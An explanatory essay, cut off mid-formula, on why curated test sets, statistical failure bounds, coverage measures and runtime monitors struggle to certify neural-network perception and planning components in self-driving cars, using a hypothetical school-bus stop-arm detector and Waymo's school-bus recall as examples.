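# Why tests and runtime monitors struggle to certify learned driving components

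## What is a learned driving component, and what would it mean to certify one?

A self-driving car runs on software that turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers write part of that software as explicit rules. The rest consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many numbers that are adjusted during training. Cars that depend on such networks already carry passengers with no human driver. Waymo, a unit of Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles this way, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

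Certifying a learned component means accepting, on stated evidence, that it will behave well enough wherever its makers intend the car to drive. The evidence is always a finite number of recorded images and miles, and the car will keep encountering scenes that the recordings don't include.

### From camera frame to brakes

Suppose a school bus has stopped on the far side of a two-lane road and a child is waiting at the kerb. A camera frame of this scene reaches the car's computer as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Perception software combines the grid with data from the other sensors to identify and locate the bus, the child and the lane edges. Prediction software estimates what the bus and the child will do over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control software converts it into a steering angle and brake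 pressure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes this four-part pipeline as the traditional design. Part of the design's appeal is that each module has a clear technical objective, so engineers can more easily trace a failure to its source.

The learned share of the pipeline has grown. In 2023, *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (Habib, Cho and colleagues) described the usual car as a hybrid, with a neural network for perception and classically engineered trajectory planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's present system, in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data and another interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. Both feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and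 generates trajectories for the car. Perception, prediction and much of planning are therefore learned. Some control software is learned too, but engineers can typically state mathematically what it should achieve (*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, 2021), for example staying within ten centimetres of the planned path, whereas they have no equivalent for perception.

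Some developers merge the stages. "End-to-end" once meant a single network that turned camera images into steering commands. Guan and colleagues find that the term now covers much more, including systems that keep recognisable intermediate stages but train them together to improve the final plan. UniAD, an influential example, organises detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning around the planning objective. Developers train the stages together because separately built modules fit together badly. For example, a perception module can score well on detection but miss what the planner needs. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has described one continuously trained network in which training corrections flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

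Merging the modules can leave engineers with less to check. In a modular car, an engineer can see whether the perception module registered the bus and compare that with the photograph. A fully merged network may not contain any number that stands for "bus", in which case the engineer can judge only the trajectory. Waymo trains its model end to end but keeps explicit outputs such as objects and road elements, partly so that other software can validate the car's decisions while it drives. NVIDIA, which sells driving software to carmakers, pairs an end-to-end system with a separate, safety-certified perception and planning system. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and describe what the designs contain, not how well the checks work.

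### Training and testing a stop-arm detector

American school buses have a hinged stop sign, called the stop arm, that swings out from the driver's side while children board or leave. A learned component might have the sole job of classifying a camera image of a stopped school bus as "arm out" or "arm not out", with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Its makers collect 50,000 images of stopped buses, all from daytime driving in two dry cities. People look at each image and record whether the arm is out. Their answer serves as the ground truth, the correct output for that image. The makers train the network on 45,000 of the images and hold back 5,000. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network an image, compares the output with the ground truth, and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Each held-back image and its ground truth form a test pair.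 Suppose the finished detector gives the recorded answer on 4,950 of the 5,000 test pairs, a score of 99%.

Two frames of the same bus taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the test partly measures memorization. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with a network that finds runways in images taken from landing aircraft. They divided their data by runway, with 22 runways in training and 5 different ones in validation, the set used for checks during development. The stop-arm detector's makers would likewise have to divide their images by bus and by street.

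Someone must also decide what counts as a correct output. This is easy for a yes-or-no detector. But when a network draws a box around an object, the box almost never matches the labelled one exactly, so engineers score the overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Many projects count a score of at least 0.5 as correct, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because an aircraft would rely on the result.

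On the road, nobody has written down the correct answer in advance. A human can sometimes supply one, but may be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading students. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. This account comes from preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

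A correct detector also does not guarantee that the car will behave correctly. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, attributes the fault to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes concluded that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. The cars were already yielding to the bus, so the reported fault arose after detection, and even a perfect score on stop-arm images would not have exposed it. Waymo's fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles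 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents under review happened after the company said the update was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused those incidents.

### Why labelled examples stand in for a specification

Ordinary safety software starts from written requirements. A team identifies a hazard, sets a safety goal that addresses it, and refines the goal step by step into requirements for individual pieces of code. For a door lock, the final requirement might be "if the speed exceeds 5 km/h, keep the doors locked". Reviewers can check each refinement against the one before, and testers can derive test cases from the text. The requirement covers every speed above 5 km/h, including speeds nobody tests.

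In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked what the corresponding text would be for recognising a pedestrian. "An upright figure with two legs" excludes a wheelchair user and a person half hidden by a parked van, and it includes a shop mannequin. Longer rules handle more cases correctly but still get some wrong. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules can only partly capture people's everyday categories, which also need examples.

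Writing a specification is even harder at the level of pixels. If the light dims a little or the camera moves by a centimetre, nearly every number in the grid changes, even though the image still shows a pedestrian. A colour image of one million pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, can take about 10 to the power of 7.2 million different values. A complete specification would have to sort all of these into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and anyone who could write it would not need to train a network. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) still calls translating such goals into pixel-level requirements a major open issue.

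So the labelled images serve as the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* calls the training data an "implicit specification" that is not mathematically precise. Salay and Czarnecki reject it as a substitute for a written specification, because a written requirement applies to a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set covers only the inputs it contains, and nothing guarantees that those represent the rest. The stop-arm images establish what the detector should report for 50,000 photographs, but not what it should report for a bus in heavy rain.

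Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the checking methods recommended in ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, no longer apply when a component lacks a specification or a readable implementation. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply, even if people can read the implementation. If there is a specification but the implementation is unreadable, as with a neural network, almost all of the testing methods still apply but about three quarters of the verification methods do not. A neural network for perception lacks both a specification and a readable implementation.

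Engineers have found partial replacements for precise specifications. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that it was hard to specify every function precisely and that the team had high-level metrics for things like safety and traffic comfort. Engineers can also write requirements for the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This one links each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports. One data requirement is that every sample with pedestrians shall contain exactly one pedestrian. Reviewers can check whether the data meets that requirement, but it constrains only the examples, not what the network will do on inputs that fall between them.

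### Three regions of input space

In the set of all images the stop-arm detector could receive, three regions matter for certification, and people easily confuse them.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The standard definition, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and required features of the road or traffic. In this example, the detector's ODD is city streets from dawn to dusk, in dry weather or rain, without snow.

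The training distribution is the pattern of inputs the training data came from, which here is dry daytime streets in two cities. An input from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD).

The model scope of a particular trained model *f* is the set of all inputs *x* for which the output *f*(*x*) is acceptable. Retraining the detector on the same images can change its scope even though the ODD and the training distribution stay the same. Nobody can determine the scope's full boundary, because that would require the ground truth for every possible input.

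The invented detector shows how the regions come apart:

| Image of a stopped bus | In the ODD? | In the training distribution? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry noon, arm in plain view, correct report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dry noon, arm edge-on to the camera, detector misses it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rain at dusk, correct report | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rain at dusk, reflections hide the arm, detector misses it | Yes | No | No |
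| Snow, correct report | No | No | Yes |

Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the ODD for their landing task and found that only 7,868, about 64%, were inside it. The rest showed the runway from positions or angles outside the permitted approach, so the team removed them before training. Otherwise, the network would have learned partly from situations it was never supposed to handle. A test set with the same flaw would have included irrelevant successes and failures in the score.

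### Where monitoring can take place

Because tests leave these gaps, developers add runtime monitors, which are software that checks a component's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback, such as a controlled stop. A monitor before the stop-arm detector could reject an image that is too dark or was taken outside the permitted area. A monitor inside the network could compare intermediate values with those that usually accompany correct answers. A monitor at the output could look for low confidence or an arm that seems to appear and vanish several times a second.

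Other checks apply to the vehicle as a whole. Aslam and colleagues run several different perception networks side by side, exclude one if its output differs too much from the others, and keep a rule-based lidar system as a backup. Waymo uses a separate layer to check every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so any learned part of it raises the same certification question as the components it checks.

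Waymo uses another model, the Critic, to search driving records from across its fleet for bad behaviour. Monitoring at this level finds bad behaviour after it has happened. Field monitoring found the first known case behind the school-bus recall, on 22 September 2025, after the car had already driven on.

### What certification must claim

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The first global regulation for driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, similarly requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Both demands cover everything the car will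 meet in its defined conditions, and any recording contains almost none of it.

For the stop-arm detector, the strictest version of the claim is that the whole ODD lies inside the model scope, so the detector never errs where its makers intend it to work. A 99% score cannot justify that claim. A weaker version allows errors but requires that, when the car drives within its ODD, the probability of an input falling outside the model scope stays below some small number ε, and that the rest of the vehicle keeps the remaining errors from causing unreasonable risk. ε must be smaller for missed arms, which can send the car past children crossing the road, than for false "arm out" detections, which leave it waiting behind a bus for no reason.

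Even the weaker claim needs care, because a low average error rate can hide a kind of situation in which the detector always fails. Suppose one bus in a thousand has its arm mounted unusually low, and the detector misses all of them. This raises the overall error rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but the children who ride those buses get no protection from the detector. "Acceptable over the whole ODD" therefore has to mean acceptable in each kind of situation that matters, including kinds the makers did not think to list.

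Developers who cannot show this can restrict the conditions further, an option the York guidance mentions. The detector's makers could remove rain from the ODD, which would help if its errors cluster in rain. But an ODD is defined by weather, roads and hours, and a network's errors need not match those categories. For example, no restriction on weather or time of day would exclude the low-mounted arm.

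## What does passing a curated test set prove about inputs outside it?

The stop-arm detector gave the wrong answer on 50 of its 5,000 test images. Suppose its makers improve it, collect 10,000 new camera frames of stopped buses, and find that it gets every one right. If those frames are a random sample of the frames the detector will process on the road, the result puts an upper limit on its failure rate there, though that limit is above zero despite the perfect score. But a curated test set, which people select and label for testing, usually isn't a random sample.

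### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the probability that the detector gives a wrong answer on a random frame from its operational design domain. It gets one frame right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent frames in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The makers don't know *p*, but they can work out which values of *p* would make a perfect run surprising. If a surprise is anything with a chance below 5%, the largest value of *p* that remains plausible satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives

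*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*.

For 10,000 frames without an error, the bound is 0.0003, or three errors in every 10,000 frames. A camera that delivers 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector with a perfect test score could still make about 11 errors an hour if it errs at the bound. Most of them may be harmless, since other software can discount a single odd frame. To bring the bound down to one error an hour, the makers would need 108,000 frames without an error. To bring it down to one error in a thousand hours, they would need 108 million.

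Statisticians attach "95% confidence" to this bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). This describes how the test behaves and doesn't mean that the detector has a 95% probability of being good enough. To get such a probability, one has to take the Bayesian approach of starting with a belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results.

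*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for a Bayesian observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving a further time *t*. The system has only a 50% chance of lasting as long again without failure, and a 95% chance of lasting one nineteenth as long. For the detector, 10,000 correct frames would give a 95% chance that the next 526, less than a minute of driving, are also correct.

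A test can support a claim even if it finds some errors, as long as there are few enough. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical component that recognises stop signs and must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of them. On 100,000 images that each contain a stop sign, 0.2% would be 200 misses, but the component has to miss fewer than 149, because a slightly worse component could miss just under 200 by luck.

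### Four conditions on the test set

A test set can contain far fewer independent results than frames. Ten thousand frames at 10 a second make up less than 17 minutes of video. Suppose they consist of 200 frames of each of 50 buses, and that the detector either succeeds on every frame of a given bus or fails on every one. The test then contains 50 independent results, and the bound becomes 5.8% of buses. A sample of 50 buses can also easily miss rare kinds. If one bus in a thousand has a low-mounted stop arm, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes none. Ten thousand different buses would almost certainly include several.

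Failures in driving software tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022) review the reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A program fails on certain regions of its input space, and the inputs from a moving vehicle change gradually, so they can enter such a region and stay there for a while. A sudden change in driving conditions can also cause a series of consecutive mistakes. In some of the cases Salako and Zhao analysed, a test run without failures justified less confidence than one with a few. This may be because a perfect run could mean either that failures are rare or that they come in bursts and none has started yet, while a few isolated failures would count against the second explanation. They also found cases in which assuming independence did no harm, so correlation doesn't always make a bound based on that assumption too optimistic. But an assessor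 needs a reason to think that a given test set is one of those cases.

**Representative sampling.** The bound applies to frames drawn with the same frequencies as on the road, which software engineers call the operational profile. People who build test sets often deliberately include a larger share of rare and difficult scenes because these are more informative than ordinary ones. Suppose a test set contains 5,000 dry frames and 5,000 rainy ones, and the detector gets 5 of the dry frames and 100 of the rainy ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 1.05%. In a city where one bus encounter in ten happens in rain, the expected rate would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. Where four in ten happen in rain, it would be 0.86%.

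This reweighting is legitimate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version, which multiplies the failure rate in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, then adds the products. The method needs representative frames within each type and reliable frequencies, which change as roads and roadworks change. If the makers chose the rainy frames because they looked difficult, the 2% isn't the failure rate in rain.

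Some inputs will come from outside the intended conditions. In the stop-sign example, the component is meant for public streets in Germany, but a car may cross into France. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the component fails on every such input, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. If 0.05% of inputs come from outside, they account for a quarter of the permitted 0.2% failure rate, so the test has to show a failure rate of at most about 0.15% on inputs within the intended conditions.

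If the person who labelled a frame made the same mistake as the detector, the frame counts as a pass. Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, and add the rate of labelling faults to the measured failure rate. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the number of misses the stop-sign component may make in 100,000 images falls from just under 149 to just under 64, and a perfect score on 10,000 frames supports a failure-rate bound of 0.0013 instead of 0.0003. If two labels in a thousand are wrong, labelling faults use up the whole 0.2% allowance, and no test result could establish the claim under this rule.

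The assumption is harsh, since many labelling faults have nothing to do with the detector's errors. But Kläs and colleagues point out that images that are hard to label are often also the ones a network gets wrong, so one can't treat the two kinds of error as unrelated.

Failure logs can also leave out too much. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They found that an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion from such a log even when trying to use it cautiously. For the stop-arm detector, four errors in 50,000 frames could be four needless waits behind a bus or four missed stop arms.

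Developers rarely test only once, and reusing the same test set makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose they try 20 versions of the detector on the same 10,000 frames and keep one that passes them all. If every version has a true failure rate equal to the bound of 0.0003, each has a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 passes by luck. The developers can correct for this by allowing each version a 0.25% chance of a lucky pass instead of 5%, which roughly doubles the bound to 6/*n* for *n* frames.

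That correction works when engineers choose the 20 versions in advance. In practice, they look at the failures, collect similar images, retrain, and test again on the same frames. Nobody can then say how many versions they have effectively tried, and the test frames have influenced training even if none of them entered the training data. A fresh test set solves the problem, but engineers have to collect and label it.

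### From frames to whole vehicles

The same arithmetic applies to miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND Corporation, examines how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For that rate, the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

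That is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the rate to within 20%, and to show that the cars are 20% better than human drivers. The figures below use 95% confidence. With the mileage in the last row, the test would also have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the driving should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
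|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When the study appeared, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo has since reported more than 200 million driverless miles, which exceeds every figure in the injury and crash columns, so the study was too pessimistic about those two outcomes, at least in terms of mileage. For deaths, 200 million miles is still below the smallest figure and is about a fiftieth of the mileage needed to show a 20% improvement.

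All the figures assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same as the miles accumulate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, describes this as the study's premise. He still agrees with the study's conclusion that someone whose only evidence is accident-free driving has to wait a long time.

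Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If the software handles *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, its chance of failing within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). At 10 inputs a second, the target requires *p* to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take about 114 years to produce one. A sound estimate would require more than one failure, and therefore even longer testing.

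Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. Human driving is close to this. At 25 miles an hour, its 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles come to about 2.7 per ten million hours, so a car three times as safe would be in the ultrareliable range.

At 10 frames a second, the human rate is about 8 × 10⁻¹² deaths per frame. The bound from 10,000 perfect frames is roughly 40 million times larger. The detector itself doesn't need an error rate as low as the human death rate, because very few wrong frames lead to a death. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on showing that the rest of the vehicle makes frame errors harmless, and testing the detector provides no evidence about that.

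### Adding what engineers already believe

Zhao, Robu and colleagues object that the RAND study leaves out everything engineers know before road testing starts. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states one limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". The method then uses the least favourable set of detailed beliefs that fits this statement.

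In the least favourable case for this example, the car has a 90% chance of being exactly a hundred times safer than a person and a 10% chance of being very slightly worse. Those are odds of nine to one. For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a person, the assessor needs odds of nineteen to one, so the driving evidence has to slightly more than double the starting odds. About 69 million miles without a death is enough, because the worse car would have a little over a 50% chance of causing a death within that distance. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds begin at one to nine and the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

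I doubt this escapes the RAND result. The cut from 275 million miles to 69 million comes from the assessor's prior 90% confidence, which somebody has to justify. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest basing it on a safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify in the usual way. That may be reasonable for the vehicle, but they accept that engineers can't yet prove the learned component's design correct. Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about software in general. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must essentially believe in the million hours from the start.

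### What retraining does to the evidence

All of these results concern one fixed network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only if they ran on the same version of the software. Results from an earlier version can sometimes help with conventional code, because engineers can trace what a change affects. The paper considers this likely to be infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain their workings well enough. Retraining can alter every parameter in the network, including those that previously produced correct answers.

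A software change introduced the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. One form of the problem is what machine-learning researchers call "catastrophic forgetting", when a network loses old abilities while learning new ones. Stocco and Tonella's *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* lists retesting among the challenges for any monitor that keeps learning on the road, so the difficulty also applies to the software meant to catch the errors.

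Some kinds of evidence are easier to renew after an update than others. The stop-arm detector's makers can run a retrained version on the same 10,000 frames in minutes and recover the full bound, as long as those frames played no part in the retraining, but nobody can repeat 200 million miles of public driving for each update.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers how evidence from earlier driving can still be used when an unchanged car moves to a new area. If an assessor has some confidence that the car will do no worse there, the earlier driving counts in its favour, but the benefit levels off as the old miles accumulate. The paper leaves software updates to future work. A similar argument for a retrained network would have to start from confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is what the makers need to find out.

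### Estimating what the sample missed

Even a large random sample will lack some kinds of scene. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate how often the missing kinds together occur on the road, which he credited to Alan Turing. Given *n* independent observations sorted into types, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen type is the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by *n*.

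Suppose the detector's makers record 2,000 separate encounters with stopped buses and sort them by weather, light, bus model, arm position and whatever blocks the view. They find 140 types, 60 of which appear only once. So an estimated 60/2,000, or 3%, of future encounters will be of a type missing from the sample. A fleet that passes 500 stopped buses a day would have about 15 such encounters daily.

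This works because an encounter removed at random from the 2,000 can be treated as if it were new. Its type will be missing from the other 1,999 only if that type appeared just once. Sixty types did, so the chance is 60 in 2,000.

If the detector handles all 2,000 encounters correctly, the zero-failure bound puts its overall failure rate at most at about 0.15%, including failures on types the sample missed. Those types make up an estimated 3% of encounters, so the detector could still fail on every encounter in one twentieth of that 3%, which could easily include the low-mounted arm.

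The Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely people divide scenes into types. If the makers stop recording the position of the arm, many rare types merge into common ones, and the estimate may fall from 3% to 0.5% although neither the detector nor the road has changed. The estimate also fails on curated data. If a team removes near-duplicates until it has one example of each type, the formula gives a 100% chance that the next scene will be of a new type. Nor does the estimate measure how often the detector fails, since the detector may well handle most unfamiliar scenes correctly.

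### Coverage measures

Developers can use combinatorial testing to try to fill any gaps that random sampling leaves. They list the conditions that might matter and cover their combinations. Ten conditions, such as weather, light and traffic, with four settings each, have 4¹⁰ or about a million complete combinations, which is more than most teams can test. But there are only 720 pairs of settings, and each test contains 45 of them, so about 30 well-chosen tests can include every pair.

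Testing every pair of conditions takes few tests and can find faults that need two conditions at once. It is much less likely to find a fault that needs three, such as rain, low sun and a low-mounted arm. The ten conditions have 7,680 three-way combinations and each test contains 120, so 30 tests can cover fewer than half. The list of conditions may also be incomplete. If nobody thought to list arm height, the tests can cover every pair on the list without ever varying it.

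Full coverage doesn't yield a failure rate either. Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that even at 100% of a coverage target, the remaining risk is unknown, because the target measures which parts of the input space have been tested. A test in heavy rain at dusk counts the same whether the car spends a tenth of its time in those conditions or one minute a year. They also criticise the arbitrary choices in dividing continuous quantities like rainfall into steps. Aslam and colleagues accept that testing every conceivable scenario is infeasible and that uncertainty about uncovered cases will remain.

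Other measures of a test set use the network's internal activity. Programmers have long checked what share of a program's lines their tests execute. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons (the network's basic computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Low coverage would mean that much of the network has never been active during testing.

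Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. An unexecuted line of code may contain an instruction that no test has checked, but a network spreads its behaviour over many neurons, and an error can come from an unusual combination of values in neurons that have all been active before. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether pursuing higher coverage produces better tests by generating inputs with and without an incentive to raise it. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural-looking inputs, and wrong answers concentrated in fewer categories. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a test set is thorough, let alone that the network is safe.

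### Tests that need no labels

Labelling is slow, which limits how many inputs a team can test. Metamorphic testing needs no labels because it compares two of the network's outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the correct answer the same or change it predictably, then checks whether the network's output does the same. If the detector reports "arm out" for a photograph, it should report the same when the tester darkens the photograph slightly. If the answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

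In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to networks that steer a car from camera images. They added artificial rain, fog and blur to road photographs, looked for large changes in the steering angle, and found thousands of apparent errors in three networks from a public competition. In a similar example from Stocco and Tonella, a simulated car steered by the DAVE-2 network takes a right-hand bend at 30 miles an hour in sunshine, but leaves the track there when the simulator adds rain, which the network never saw in training.

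Consistency is a weaker property than correctness. A detector that misses the low-mounted arm in both the original photograph and the darkened one passes the test. The rule that the output should stay the same can also be wrong, because in thick enough fog a car should drive differently and a detector should lose confidence. A network that copes with artificial rain may still fail in real rain, which also brings spray, reflections and drops on the lens.

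### Searching for failures

A program can generate such variations automatically and keep adjusting them to make the car perform worse. Developers usually run these searches in simulation, where crashes do no damage. The searches can find failures in an afternoon that road testing might not find in years, and each failure gives engineers something to fix.

Whether directed tests make a car safer than the same number of random tests depends on where the fault is. Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the two with a small model. In their model, a car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction *q* of ordinary driving scenarios, and engineers fix it completely if a test reveals it. After *t* random tests, the fault remains with probability (1 − *q*)ᵗ. If each directed test reveals the fault with probability *d*, it remains after *t* directed tests with probability (1 − *d*)ᵗ. Directed tests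 therefore do better only if *d* is larger than *q*.

If a fault affects one scenario in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. With the same number of tests, a search that hits the fault once in 100 attempts will almost certainly find it. But a search that concentrates on the wrong kind of scene might hit it only once in 100,000 attempts, and would then miss it 99% of the time.

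The model also covers dividing tests equally among scenario types. With 100 types and 1,000 tests, each type gets ten. Random testing would on average give one test to a type that makes up 0.1% of driving and 200 to a type that makes up 20%, so equal division is better when the fault lies in the rare type and worse when it lies in the common one.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about a third for some large systems. So a search could find many faults whose removal barely changes the failure rate, while random testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first.

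In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main uncertainty then shifts from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what one can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

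An invented example from Zhao and colleagues shows how a large simulated sample can still leave doubt about the rate on the road. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The team wants to be 95% sure that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. It reaches only 83%, so it improves the simulator, which then passes the check. Another 50,000 simulated scenarios give a rate of 2.83%, with a margin of about 0.15 points. That margin applies only to the rate in the simulator. The check allowed the road rate to differ from it by up to two points, more than ten times the margin, and running more simulations does not reduce that allowance. The check is even harder for rare events such as deaths, because a small sample from the road will usually contain none.

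A search that finds nothing is strong evidence against a serious fault only if it would probably have found one. Suppose the makers think there is a 50% chance that the detector has a serious undiscovered fault. If their search would find such a fault nine times in ten, finding nothing reduces that probability to about 9%. If it would find the fault one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47%. The makers usually can't tell which case they are in, because the chance of finding a fault depends on what the fault is.

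Random tests avoid much of this difficulty. If the tests match the road, a fault they seldom hit is one the car will seldom hit, which makes the 3/*n* bound possible. A directed search doesn't match the road in this way, so 10,000 searches that find no fault don't give a failure rate. The makers could plant known faults in copies of the detector and count how many the search finds, but they can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

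## Does matching recorded answers show that a planner drives safely?

A yes-or-no detector is easy to grade, but a planner has no single right output. When a parked truck blocks part of a lane, a good driver might slow down and wait, move over early, or move over late. A recording shows only what one driver did on one occasion. A test that treats it as the ground truth counts every other choice as an error, including the safe ones.

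Most tests against recordings are open-loop. A program gives the planner the data from one moment of a recorded drive and compares the planner's proposed trajectory with what the human driver did next. It then moves on to the next recorded moment, whatever the planner proposed. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated car follows the proposed trajectory, so the planner's next input depends on where the car ends up.

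### Distance from a recorded path

The usual open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between where the plan would put the car and where the human driver was at the same time. For a plan with *T* points, where *ŷ*ₜ is the planned position at step *t* and *y*ₜ the recorded one,

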